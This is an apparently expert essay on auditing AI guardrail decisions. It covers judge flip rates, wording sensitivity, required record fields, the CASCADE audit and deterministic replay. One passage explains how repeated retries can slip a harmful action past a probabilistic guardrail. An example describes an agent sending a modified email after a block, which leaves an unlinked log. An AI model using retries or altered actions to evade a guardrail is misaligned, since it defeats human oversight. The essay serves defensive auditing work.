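Let $p$ be the probability that the guardrail blocks a particular action. Two independent runs disagree if one blocks and the other allows. That can happen in two orders, each with probability $p(1-p)$, so

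$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$, the runs disagree half the time, which is the maximum for two possible verdicts. At $p = 0.02$, they disagree about 4% of the time ($2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98$). If the guardrail can also refer an action to a person, the maximum rises to two thirds.

An employee whose email was blocked already knows one of the two results. If $p$ is 0.02, a second run will allow the email 98% of the time. A guardrail that only rarely blocks a given action by mistake will therefore nearly always allow it on a retry.

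By the same arithmetic, an agent that keeps trying a harmful action is more likely to get it past the guardrail eventually. If the guardrail blocks a certain upload 98% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 18% chance of getting it through at least once. In practice the attempts may not be independent, for instance if the guardrail's input includes its own earlier verdicts.

An average flip rate also doesn't show how the disagreement is spread across actions. A rate of 5% could mean that every action has a 2.6% chance of receiving its less common verdict, or that a tenth of the actions are equally likely to receive either verdict while the verdicts on the rest never change. Experiments have found a pattern much closer to the second.

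### Measured flip rates

Ayyagari had four language models act as judges that compare two AI answers to the same question and pick the better one. The answers never changed, the temperature was zero, and each judge repeated every comparison ten times on the same cloud platform. The flip rates below are the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, averaged over all comparisons in two standard test sets:

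| Judge | Arena-Hard, 5,000 comparisons | AlpacaEval 2, 8,050 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |

On Arena-Hard, the main judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, as they would if one verdict came up 72% of the time. Larsen's percentages include every case where the verdict changed across five runs, so they would be higher than Ayyagari's even if the models were equally stable.

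Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost deterministic, so a language-model judge can be consistent. But Ayyagari did not turn off caching. If the platform sometimes returned a stored answer instead of running the model again, the true rates of inconsistency are higher. The experiment doesn't show which of the causes above produced the inconsistency.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found a much higher rate. A pinned version of GPT-4.1, run at temperature zero, compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times in one day. On an identical rerun, 21.2% of the outcomes changed. Only 2.0% were full reversals, and the rest moved into or out of a tie. Yorke had chosen two closely matched models, so many comparisons were close to a tie. Outcomes changed 43.4% of the time for prompts that a separate run had scored as an exact tie, and about 5% of the time for those with the clearest preferences.

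When Yorke's instructions asked GPT-4.1 to reason first, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when they asked only for a label. The label-only instructions also left out some other steps, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap. If it accounts for much of it, asking for a written rationale gives auditors something to examine but makes the verdict harder to repeat.

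Switching from the default instructions to label-only ones also changed 41.6% of outcomes, about twice as many as a plain rerun did. Auto mode's classifier had a similar format change in 2026, when it began scoring severity in most sessions instead of writing explanations. Yorke's result suggests that such a change could alter many borderline verdicts.

GPT-4.1's overall score for the two models, by contrast, varied by only about one point between runs, because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, its judgement shifted towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49. A guardrail's error rate could be just as steady from week to week while many individual verdicts changed, and that steadiness would not help a person whose email was blocked.

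These judges compare answers rather than guard agents, so applying their flip rates to guardrails is an inference. The causes of variation are the same, but a guardrail's flip rate depends on how many actions fall near its threshold. Most agent actions are probably clearer cases than a choice between two similar answers.

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same harmless and harmful inputs to several systems. They found that language-model judges changed their safety decisions on 4.0% to 8.6% of repeated cases, while some dedicated classifiers rarely changed theirs.

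### The same policy in different words

A guardrail's verdict can also depend on the policy's wording, which reruns can't reveal because they keep the wording the same. For example, "Do not send staff data outside the company, except to its accountants" means the same as a policy that lists the exception for accountants first and the ban second. The payroll email should get the same verdict under both.

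Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on judges that read a record of what an agent did, together with a written policy, and answer "safe" or "unsafe". This is much closer to a guardrail's work, although these judges look at the whole record afterwards instead of one action beforehand. The researchers rewrote the policy by rearranging sentences, by swapping phrases such as "must not" for "is prohibited from", and by moving exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. Weng and colleagues then counted how many more verdicts changed than on a plain rerun at temperature zero:

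| Judge | Changed on a plain rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most consistent verdicts on reruns, but moving the exceptions changed another 6.4% of its verdicts. A team that only reran it would have missed this. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five judges, varied a fair amount on reruns but had no measurable response to wording.

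Some of these changes are excusable because the case was hard, so Weng and colleagues used human labels made under a strict and a lenient standard to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. Of all the verdict changes in the four smaller judges, 18% to 43% occurred on clear cases under an equivalent rewrite. The researchers treat this range as an upper bound because some rewrites moved an exception to the front, which may change its emphasis. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34% of changes. On clear cases alone, equivalent rewrites changed roughly 3% to 7% more verdicts than reruns did.

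For GPT-5.6 Sol, 31% of the changes were on clear cases. But its verdicts changed no more often under the rewrites than on reruns of the original text, so random variation is a more likely cause than wording.

In one of the clear cases, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge labeled the refusal "unsafe" on every rerun, but "safe" once the exceptions came first. The second verdict looks better, so the judge had apparently been consistently wrong.

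The judges responded to real changes in the rules, but also to irrelevant details. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". Adding version numbers and notes about review committees to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". The highest figure was for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when rerun with no changes to the prompt. This is a problem for auditing, because a version number in the prompt is an obvious way to record which policy applied.

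An organisation can't rely on someone else's test of the same model, because the model's sensitivity to wording can change with the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to wording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one.

Running a guardrail several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the effect of noise, but not the effect of wording, because every run uses the same words. The guardrail could block the payroll email in ten out of ten runs because of where one clause appears in the policy.

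## What must the record of a decision contain?

In August 2026, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran their guardrail, CASCADE, on 5,000 test texts and recorded every decision. When they audited the records, they found that CASCADE had given different verdicts on identical texts, and that sampling, rounding and wording were not the cause. They also found that they had not stored the final score or the threshold, on which most of the verdicts depended.

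CASCADE screens text before it reaches an application whose language model can call tools. A rule module checks for suspicious patterns, and a second stage compares the text with 565 reference examples to give it a semantic score. A policy stage combines the results into a final score. According to the documentation, CASCADE blocks a text if its final score is 0.49 or higher, refers it to a person if the score is lower but at least 0.36, and otherwise allows it. In an optional stage, a small language model reviews some of the referred texts. Without that stage, CASCADE allowed 1,525 texts, referred 3,424 and blocked 51.

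### What the CASCADE records could show

The test set accidentally contained 1,120 groups of identical texts. CASCADE gave inconsistent verdicts in 13 of these groups, and the verdict that differed was always on one of the first 48 texts of the run. In twelve of the groups, it blocked a malicious text early on and referred later copies to a person. In the other group, it allowed a harmless text early on and referred it later.

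The records showed this pattern, but the auditors had to look in the source code for its cause. A calibration component supplies the thresholds for each request, and it uses different thresholds until it has processed a minimum number of requests, 50 by default. The verdict on a text therefore depended on how many texts CASCADE had already processed. Rerunning the whole set in the same order should reproduce the pattern, so it isn't noise. But rerunning one text on a freshly started copy could give a different verdict, because the copy would still be using the initial thresholds.

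All 24 blocks for a high score happened during the warm-up. Although the auditors had built the system themselves, they could not establish which block threshold applied after the warm-up, or which of the two sets of thresholds was intended.

The review threshold was also unclear. The code contained four candidates (0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49), and the deployment files set it to 0.42. The auditors worked out the real value from the recorded scores. The second stage lowers the semantic score of some harmless-looking texts to exactly 0.05 below the review threshold and raises the score of others to exactly 0.02 below it. In the records, 158 texts scored 0.31 and 88 scored 0.34, and both clusters point to 0.36. None of the other candidates had matching clusters.

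Even with the threshold known, nobody can check an individual referral, because CASCADE compares the threshold with the final score and the records contain only the semantic score. Of the 1,552 texts recorded as below the review threshold, 1,030 had a semantic score of 0.36 or more.

The other 27 blocks came from CASCADE's output guard, which should stop responses that leak passwords or keys. The pipeline ran it on the first 100 characters of the input instead of the response. Of the 27 blocked texts, 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The recorded reason for each block was that the score was *below* the review threshold, which is a reason to allow a text. The project's documentation stated that the output guard had not blocked anything.

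The auditors found the real cause by comparing blocked texts with allowed ones. A word such as "password" or "token" appeared in the first 100 characters of 24 of the 27 blocked texts and of none of the 1,525 allowed ones. They then found from the code that only the output guard could turn an allow into a block. They did not identify which pattern had matched the other three blocked texts.

The audit covered a single system, in a test rather than in real use. But the faults are ordinary, and each points to something a decision record should contain.

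### The input and the proposed action

A record needs the exact input the guardrail received, after any removal or shortening by the software. Someone who read one of the 23 harmless texts in full would not have known that the output guard had received only 100 characters. Many of the texts were in the test set twice, once alone and once after a standard 96-character introduction. In 22 of these pairs, the guard blocked the harmless text when it was alone, but CASCADE allowed it after the introduction, because the guard then received little more than the introduction. Auto mode's classifier also works from partial input, since it doesn't receive tool results.

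The record must also contain the proposed action and its arguments. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor can't check that claim for a given email if the record shows only that the agent used its email tool. The auditor also needs the recipient and a hash of the attachment, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

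A record is more useful if it stores where each argument came from. *ToolFence* (2026) labels each value in the guardrail's input as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. In the payroll case, such labels would show that the employee chose the spreadsheet but the accountant's address came from an email search.

### Who was acting, and with whose permission

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers of authority behind a tool call: the person who asked, the organisation that deployed the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool itself. A valid login shows which account made the call but not that the person delegated this action, so the record must also include the permission that the agent relied on.

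In Zhao's case, an agent emails a file to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in its chat window. A click is not enough under the firm's policy, which requires a grant from a separate authorization server. A grant is a permission that a person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the attachment. The server's log is complete and contains no such grant, so the email broke the policy. A record containing only the words "approved by user" would not show whether the approval was a click or a grant.

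Similarly, the finance employee may be right that the accountant has moved but lack the authority to send staff data outside the company.

### What was running

The record must contain the versions of the model, the prompt, the policy and the code. *Faramesh* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, requires the policy's version identifier to be sufficient to retrieve the exact rules that applied at the time, which is possible only if somebody has kept them. The version should be in the record, not in the guardrail's prompt, because Weng and colleagues found that adding such details to the prompt changed some verdicts.

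The record should include hashes of the files that ran, because a component's name does not reliably identify its code. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş discovered that the rule engine they had tested alone was different from the one in their pipeline. The first flagged 2,216 of the 5,000 texts and the second flagged 3,707. The names, documentation and summary statistics had not revealed the difference, but file hashes would have.

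The record should also include sampling settings, including the temperature, the random seed and the number of times the guardrail ran. CASCADE's optional reviewer ran at temperature zero without a fixed seed, and in 23 of 360 groups of identical texts it didn't give every copy the same verdict. Storing the settings wouldn't have made those verdicts repeatable, but it lets an auditor rule out deliberate random sampling as the cause of such differences.

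Versions and settings don't include values that the software computes while it runs. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recorded the exact code revision, the model file and the main libraries, but they lacked the thresholds because the calibration component changed them during the run. The record therefore also needs the guardrail's state, meaning anything it has carried over from earlier requests that can affect the current one.

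The record must include the session's history if the guardrail is designed to base verdicts on earlier events. Tallam argues that an agent that has read confidential material may have to be stopped from sending anything outside later in the same session, even if the message would otherwise be fine. Under such a rule, the guardrail might block the payroll email after the agent had opened the payroll file, but allow the same tool call in a session where it hadn't. Both verdicts would follow the policy, but they would look inconsistent without the history.

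### How the guardrail reached its verdict

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) requires "threshold reconstructability", meaning that an auditor can rebuild the final decision rule from stored thresholds and fallback behaviour. CASCADE's records don't meet this requirement. CASCADE also adjusted its semantic scores to fit the threshold before recording them, so nobody can use them to find out how a different threshold would have performed. A guardrail should store each score before and after any adjustment.

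A person who objects to the threshold itself also needs to know who chose it and why. The CASCADE code contains two accounts of how its developers set the current thresholds. In one, they optimised them on 500 of the test texts. In the other, the thresholds followed from a change in how the system weights its scores.

The record must contain the output of every stage, because a later stage can change an earlier verdict. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched on the reviewing model, it examined 1,628 texts and recommended allowing 93 of them. A condition in the policy stage rejected all 93 recommendations, and the texts stayed with the human reviewer. The model had judged 90 of the texts not to be malicious, and it was right about 57 and wrong about 33. We know this only because the records kept the model's answers separate from the final verdicts, which alone would suggest that the model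 had never recommended allowing a text.

The output guard instead changed allows into blocks, but the recorded reason stayed the same. Other guardrails have allow-lists, exemptions for trusted users or minimum confidence levels that apply after the model has answered, and any of these can change a verdict without being recorded. One way to test for this is to send the same action through the guardrail with an exemption on and then off. If the verdict changes and the record doesn't show why, the record needs a field for the rule that last changed the verdict.

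The record also needs a separate field for errors. The system in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) denies an action if the agent's credentials have expired or the policy is unavailable. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), missing information instead leads to an "indeterminate" result or a request for fresh authorisation, with a specific reason. Both designs are cautious, but under the first, an auditor who sees only "denied" can't tell whether anything was wrong with the action itself.

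### What happened afterwards

A person may override a guardrail's verdict, and the record should show how. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a sample record for a system that labels equipment faults, which would also suit a guardrail. The system at first scored a faulty sensor (0.91) above a faulty linkage (0.84). A reviewer rejected one piece of evidence, added another and approved the linkage label. After the review, the sensor's score was −1.02. The record contains the scores before and after the review, and each step in order, with who took it and why. If the final label had replaced the first one, nobody could see what the reviewer had corrected.

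Each retry needs a link to the original decision. Without links, if an agent attempts an upload four times and is allowed once, a reviewer could see only the approval and mistake it for a clear case. Links also show when the agent changed the action. If the office agent's email to the accountant is blocked and the agent then sends the covering note without the spreadsheet, the log will show a successful email, and only the link will show that the original version was blocked.

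The record should also include what the system did. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), a draft posted with the IETF, which sets many internet standards, uses two linked records. The first commits to the exact request that the system authorised and the second to the request that it sent, so an auditor can check that the two match. Neither record shows that the action worked. *ToolFence* warns, "A recorded call does not certify that its intended operation succeeded." For an email, evidence of success would have to come from the mail server.

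### Where published lists disagree

*Auditable Agents* (2026) reduces an audit to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If any answer is missing, the paper argues, the audit's verdict is incomplete or can't be trusted. These questions all concern the agent's action, but a disputed block also raises the question of how the guardrail got from the input to its verdict. Published lists of fields to record differ a great deal on that.

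Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposed a minimum of seven fields for internet standards. An IETF working group has since adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. Here is how their list compares with three others:

| List | Fields included | Fields not included |
|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Agent; person or system it acts for; tool or resource; action and decision; time and identifier; risk state; later revocations | Arguments; versions; score and threshold; reason |
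| *Before the Tool Call* | Agent; tool; arguments; decision; time; signature | Versions; reason |
| *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* | Inputs; versions; decision; reason code | Score and threshold; the model's private reasoning |
| Chandrasekaran | Input identifier; model and policy versions; probabilities; threshold; final verdict | The input itself; arguments; reason |

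Some of these differences are reasonable. *Before the Tool Call* uses fixed rules and no model, so it has no score to store. Chandrasekaran's system is a classifier, and its list is the only one of the four with a threshold. Leaving arguments out of the seven-field minimum is harder to defend, because a log could meet that minimum without showing where the payroll email was going. Zhao notes that the working group's version still doesn't require arguments, although separate guidance from the security organisation OWASP does.

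Sources disagree about whether the record should include the guardrail's input. The logger in *PerceptFence* (2026), a system for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, stores facts about each decision but no screen text or speech. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifiers and hashes in place of the user's words, so that sensitive text doesn't leak into logs. A full record of the payroll email, for example, could contain the same staff data that the guardrail was protecting. But an auditor can use a hash only to confirm that a copy of the input is genuine. If nobody has kept a copy, the auditor can't find out what the guardrail received.

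I think the best compromise is to put a hash of each input in the general log and keep the input in a separate store that few people can open, subject to legal limits on keeping personal data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly suggests giving different readers different views of a record. Auditors would see versions, permissions and overrides. A person affected by an action would see only the part that involves them, along with the grounds for the action, the responsible provider and how to seek a remedy.

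The lists also differ on rationales. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* keeps a reason code and leaves out the model's private reasoning. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026), a server checks the agent's explanation against its own data and returns a fixed code, such as `tool_mismatch` if the agent declared one tool and proposed another. Codes are easy to count and compare, and a model can't embellish them, but they can still be wrong, as the 27 misdescribed blocks in CASCADE show. A written rationale can contain a detail that no code covers, but it may not give the real cause of the verdict. Keeping both has little downside as long as the record also shows which stage made the decision.

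The claim in *Brain API* that its record answers all six of an auditor's questions deserves some caution. The paper's single author designed the record, chose the questions and ran the test. The paper defines a complete record as having seven parts. The prototype recorded three of them fully and three in part, and it left out the context. It still scored six out of six, so the questions were easier to satisfy than the definition.

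The sixth question was whether someone could derive the decision again from the record, and this worked for all ten decisions that the author tried. The check picked the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy and confirmed that it matched the original choice. But the record already contained the pass or fail result for each option, so the check would not have detected an error in how the software applied the policy.

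### A record for the payroll email

With these fields, a record of the hypothetical payroll decision might look like this at 16:00 on the day of the block:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | No. 4107, 30 March 2026, 15:42:08 |
| User and permission | Finance employee; may send payroll files to the company's accountants |
| Agent | Office agent, version 3.2; no sub-agents |
| Proposed action | Send email to the accountant's new address, with `march_payroll.xlsx` attached; hash of the file |
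| Source of arguments | File: the user. Address: an email search |
| Input as received | Stored copy of the employee's request, the tool call and the contact list. Removed: results of earlier tool calls. Shortened: no |
| Guardrail's state | 2,318 requests since restart; the agent has opened a confidential file in this session |
| Versions | Model 2026-02; prompt 14; policy 9; code build 5521 |
| Settings | Score taken from the first word of the answer, without sampling |
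| Output of each stage | Fixed rules: no match. Model: logits of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.7 for "safe" |
| Score and threshold | 0.62; block at 0.50 or above |
| Verdict | Block, set by the model stage; no later changes |
| Reason | Code: unknown recipient. Rationale: "The message would send staff data to an unknown outside recipient." |
| Errors and defaults | None |
| Retries | No. 4108, 15:43: covering note without the attachment, allowed |
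| Review | The employee objected at 15:58; no decision yet |
| Outcome | Spreadsheet not sent; mail server confirms delivery of the covering note |

A reviewer can see from this record that the verdict followed from the score, which wasn't far above the threshold. The guardrail's input showed that the address was missing from the contact list, but the software had removed the accountant's message about the move. The block was therefore reasonable given the information the guardrail had, though the employee may still be right.

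The record doesn't show whether the new address is genuine. The address came from an incoming email, and a fraudster could easily write to a finance department and claim to be an accountant who has changed firms. But the reviewer now knows to check the address, and can phone the accountant on a number the company already had.

The next table shows what happens if the company had failed to store one of three fields:

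| Question | Without the input as received | Without the threshold | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the guardrail receive the accountant's message? | Fails | Answered | Answered |
| Did the verdict follow from the score? | Answered | Fails | Answered |
| How close was the email to being allowed? | Answered | Fails | Answered |
| Can someone run the guardrail on the same input? | Fails | Only to get a score | Answered |
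| Did the covering note reach the accountant? | Answered | Answered | Fails |

An auditor shouldn't fill such gaps by guessing. In another part of Zhao's case, no surviving record shows a grant for an email, but the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" rather than a breach of policy, because a grant may have existed. The lost log counts as a separate fault in the firm's record-keeping.

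### Why allows need the same record

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that records every decision, whether or not the action goes ahead. Deployed guardrails tend to record less about the actions they allow than about those they block, because approvals far outnumber denials. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved about a hundred actions for each one it denied.

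When a guardrail allows an action, nobody knows yet whether that decision will matter. If the accountant's new address had belonged to a fraudster and the guardrail had allowed the email, the company might have learned of it months later. Its investigators would then have needed the same fields as an employee disputing a block, including the threshold and the input. If the guardrail had logged only a short entry, they could not have filled in the rest, because values such as the guardrail's state would be gone.

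Records of allow decisions also help to explain blocks. The CASCADE auditors could trace the 27 blocks to the output guard because they could compare them with equally detailed records of the 1,525 allowed texts. Similarly, if the guardrail had allowed an email to the same address a week earlier, the finance employee could compare the two records to see whether the attachment, the policy or the score differed.

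A full record doesn't have to take up much space. The policy, prompt and settings are the same for thousands of decisions, so the company can store each version once and put its hash in the individual records. The input takes up the most space.

### What the customer of a hosted guardrail can't obtain

A company that runs its own guardrail can store all of these fields, but one that uses a provider's guardrail can record only what passes through its own systems: the proposed action and its arguments, the user, the company's own policy, the verdict with any reason the provider returns, the retries and the outcome.

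Customers can get the rest only if the provider supplies it. This includes the final input assembled by the provider's software, the output of the intermediate stages, the score, the threshold, the guardrail's state and the version of the serving software. Customers of auto mode and Auto-review, for example, have no documented way to get a score with each verdict on an agent's action.

Signals from inside the model are even less accessible. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe a defence called MINDGUARD, which traces an attack through the model's attention matrices, the numbers that determine how strongly each token influences the others. The provider and anyone who runs an open model can read these matrices, but a customer who only sends requests to an API cannot.

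Contracts can close part of this gap. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. A customer could also ask the provider to return an identifier with every verdict and to keep its own record under that identifier for an agreed time. If the provider keeps the score secret, the customer's record should mark the score as withheld. An empty field might suggest that the guardrail produced no score, and a person disputing the block would not know to ask for one.

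## Can a past decision be run again and checked?

Suppose the finance employee's objection is still open in May, and a reviewer runs the stored payroll email through the guardrail again. The company has since replaced policy 9 with policy 11, which lets finance staff send payroll files to addresses outside the contact list. The guardrail allows the email. The reviewer now knows how the company would treat the email under policy 11, but not whether the block in March followed policy 9.

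### Today's rules or the old ones

The May rerun is a re-execution, but to judge the original block, the reviewer needs what *VeriWeave Govern* calls historical replay, which applies the policy that governed the original request. The paper's software attaches a hash of the policy set to every decision, so a replay can find the right rules. It also treats the time of the decision as an input, because a rule may be published months before it takes effect. The software uses fixed rules and no language model, so replaying the same request with the same evidence, policy and time always gives the same decision and reasons.

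In a synthetic test, the system wrongly allowed an action in 6.65% of decisions when its replay component was removed, compared with none when the system was complete. The test deliberately included policy changes, so the error rate in practice would depend on how often an organisation changes its rules.

Re-execution is more useful for testing a new policy before it takes effect. An organisation can run old cases through the policy and list the ones that would get a different verdict. The May rerun is good evidence that policy 11 fixes the employee's problem.

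| Method | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The decision record | Do the recorded score, threshold and rules lead to this verdict? |
| Historical replay | The stored input and the old model, prompt, policy and software | Does the system of 30 March block this email when it runs again? |
| Re-execution | The stored input and today's system | Would the company block this email now? |

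A reviewer can sometimes reconstruct a decision without running the model. The payroll record includes the logits and the threshold, so the reviewer can confirm by simple arithmetic that the score required a block. But the reviewer has to trust that the model produced those logits, because checking this would require running the model or something very close to it.

### When the old model is gone

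A past decision may become impossible to rerun within months. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. Several other models planned for testing also disappeared, and their nearest successors took their places. A successor is good enough for re-execution, but its output can't show what the old model would have done.

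Some providers help customers detect such changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returned with its answers, which helps customers track changes to the system behind a model's name but doesn't restore the old system. An organisation that runs an open model can keep its own archive of the weights and serving software. A customer of a hosted guardrail would need the provider to promise to keep the old version available, or at least to rerun disputed cases on it.

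### Fixing the order of addition

Even with the old model, a replay may produce slightly different logits, because the order in which the server adds numbers depends on its load. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by using the same order whatever the load. To do this, Thinking Machines had to change the three operations in which a language model adds up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, which requires the sum of their squares. The kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core of the chip. If there are more tokens than cores, each core works through several tokens in turn, and the order of addition within each sum stays the same. If there are fewer, the kernel leaves some cores idle instead of splitting the sums.

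Matrix multiplication produces a grid of numbers, each of which is a long sum. The kernel divides the grid into tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes all its sums. Ordinary software chooses the tile size, and sometimes a different chip instruction, to suit the batch size. The batch-invariant version uses the same configuration for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

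Attention, in which each token draws on earlier ones, is the hardest operation to make reproducible. Servers cache intermediate results for earlier tokens, and some kernels add up cached and new tokens separately. With 80 cached tokens, 48 new ones and blocks of 32, that takes three blocks plus two. Processing all 128 tokens together takes four, so the sums are grouped differently. Putting the new tokens into the cache before the addition starts solves this.

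Long texts cause a further problem, because a single core would take too long to add everything up and the work has to be divided. Ordinary kernels divide it evenly into as many pieces as the chip needs at that moment, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so it would always divide 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

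With all three changes, the 1,000 completions about Richard Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with deterministic ones. A better attention kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with ordinary kernels.

### Support and cost in 2026

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable output as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta and lists the models its developers have checked, including several from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight family. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a mode that also makes random sampling repeatable, so a customer who supplies the same seed always gets the same answer to the same prompt.

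Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of 34%. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger one when eleven requests ran at once on SGLang and only one needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch-invariant kernels cut throughput by up to 74%. Much of this slowdown comes from generating long answers one token at a time. A guardrail that answers in one word uses most of its computation to process the input, so its slowdown could be quite different.

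Both groups also built methods with less overhead. Zhao, Yang and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, so that ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way, recheck it in fixed-size groups, and return to the last matching token if the results differ. They recheck only requests that need determinism, and give auditing as an example.

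For guardrails, though, the deterministic mode has to be on before the decision is made. Switching it on later doesn't recover the exact calculation behind a decision made in ordinary mode. Nobody knows in advance which blocks people will dispute, so an organisation would have to accept the overhead of that mode for every decision, or at least for every type of decision that could do serious harm.

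### What still breaks a replay

A deterministic mode doesn't always deliver identical numbers even on one machine. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared logits from the same text while they varied the batch, the way the server split up the prompt and its use of the cache. FA3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched to the last bit:

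| Serving program | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, ordinary mode | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Llama 3.1 is on vLLM's list of checked models and Gemma 3 is not, so an organisation should test its own model before relying on the setting. Most of these mismatches would be too small to change a verdict. But some occurred when the server reused cached text, which matters for guardrails because every request starts with the same policy.

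Vosti, the researchers' own program, comes with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching don't affect the logits. The proof covers only a fixed model and setup, and assumes that the compiler and chip work as expected. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

Moving to a different chip can still change the numbers a model computes. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA chips. With NVIDIA's standard library, none of the seven gave identical results on all three, even at high precision. Their own kernels, which avoid the chips' specialised matrix units and fix the order of addition, gave identical results for all seven.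 The guarantee of identical results doesn't cover attention or normalisation, so a full model's output could still differ between chips. A new version of the kernels, another number format or a different number of chips can also change the results of a replay.

They also found a simpler cause. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the model's instructions, so a test that runs past midnight gives the model different input. In tests that spanned two days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different chips, but none would have if the date had been fixed. A reviewer replaying the payroll email in May therefore needs the full text the model received on 30 March, including any date the software added.

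### Checking within a tolerance

An auditor who can't reproduce the exact numbers can check whether they are close enough. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the stored input and output, and measures how far the new numbers differ from the original ones. The largest acceptable difference is based on how much genuine runs vary across different hardware. This check is faster than the original run because the auditor already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

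Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, designed a method called Token-DiFR that needs only the output and the random seed. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to every token's logit and choosing the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can generate the same noise. If $t^*$ is the token in the record, $\hat t$ the verifier's choice, $\ell$ the verifier's logits, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature, then the token's score is

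$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The score is zero if the two tokens match, as they did more than 98% of the time in honest runs. Otherwise, it is the margin by which the verifier's token ranked above the recorded one. Suppose a guardrail classified the payroll email at temperature zero, so no noise is added, and the verifier computes logits of 1.17 for "unsafe" and 0.72 for "safe". A recorded answer of "unsafe" would score zero, and "safe" would score 0.45.

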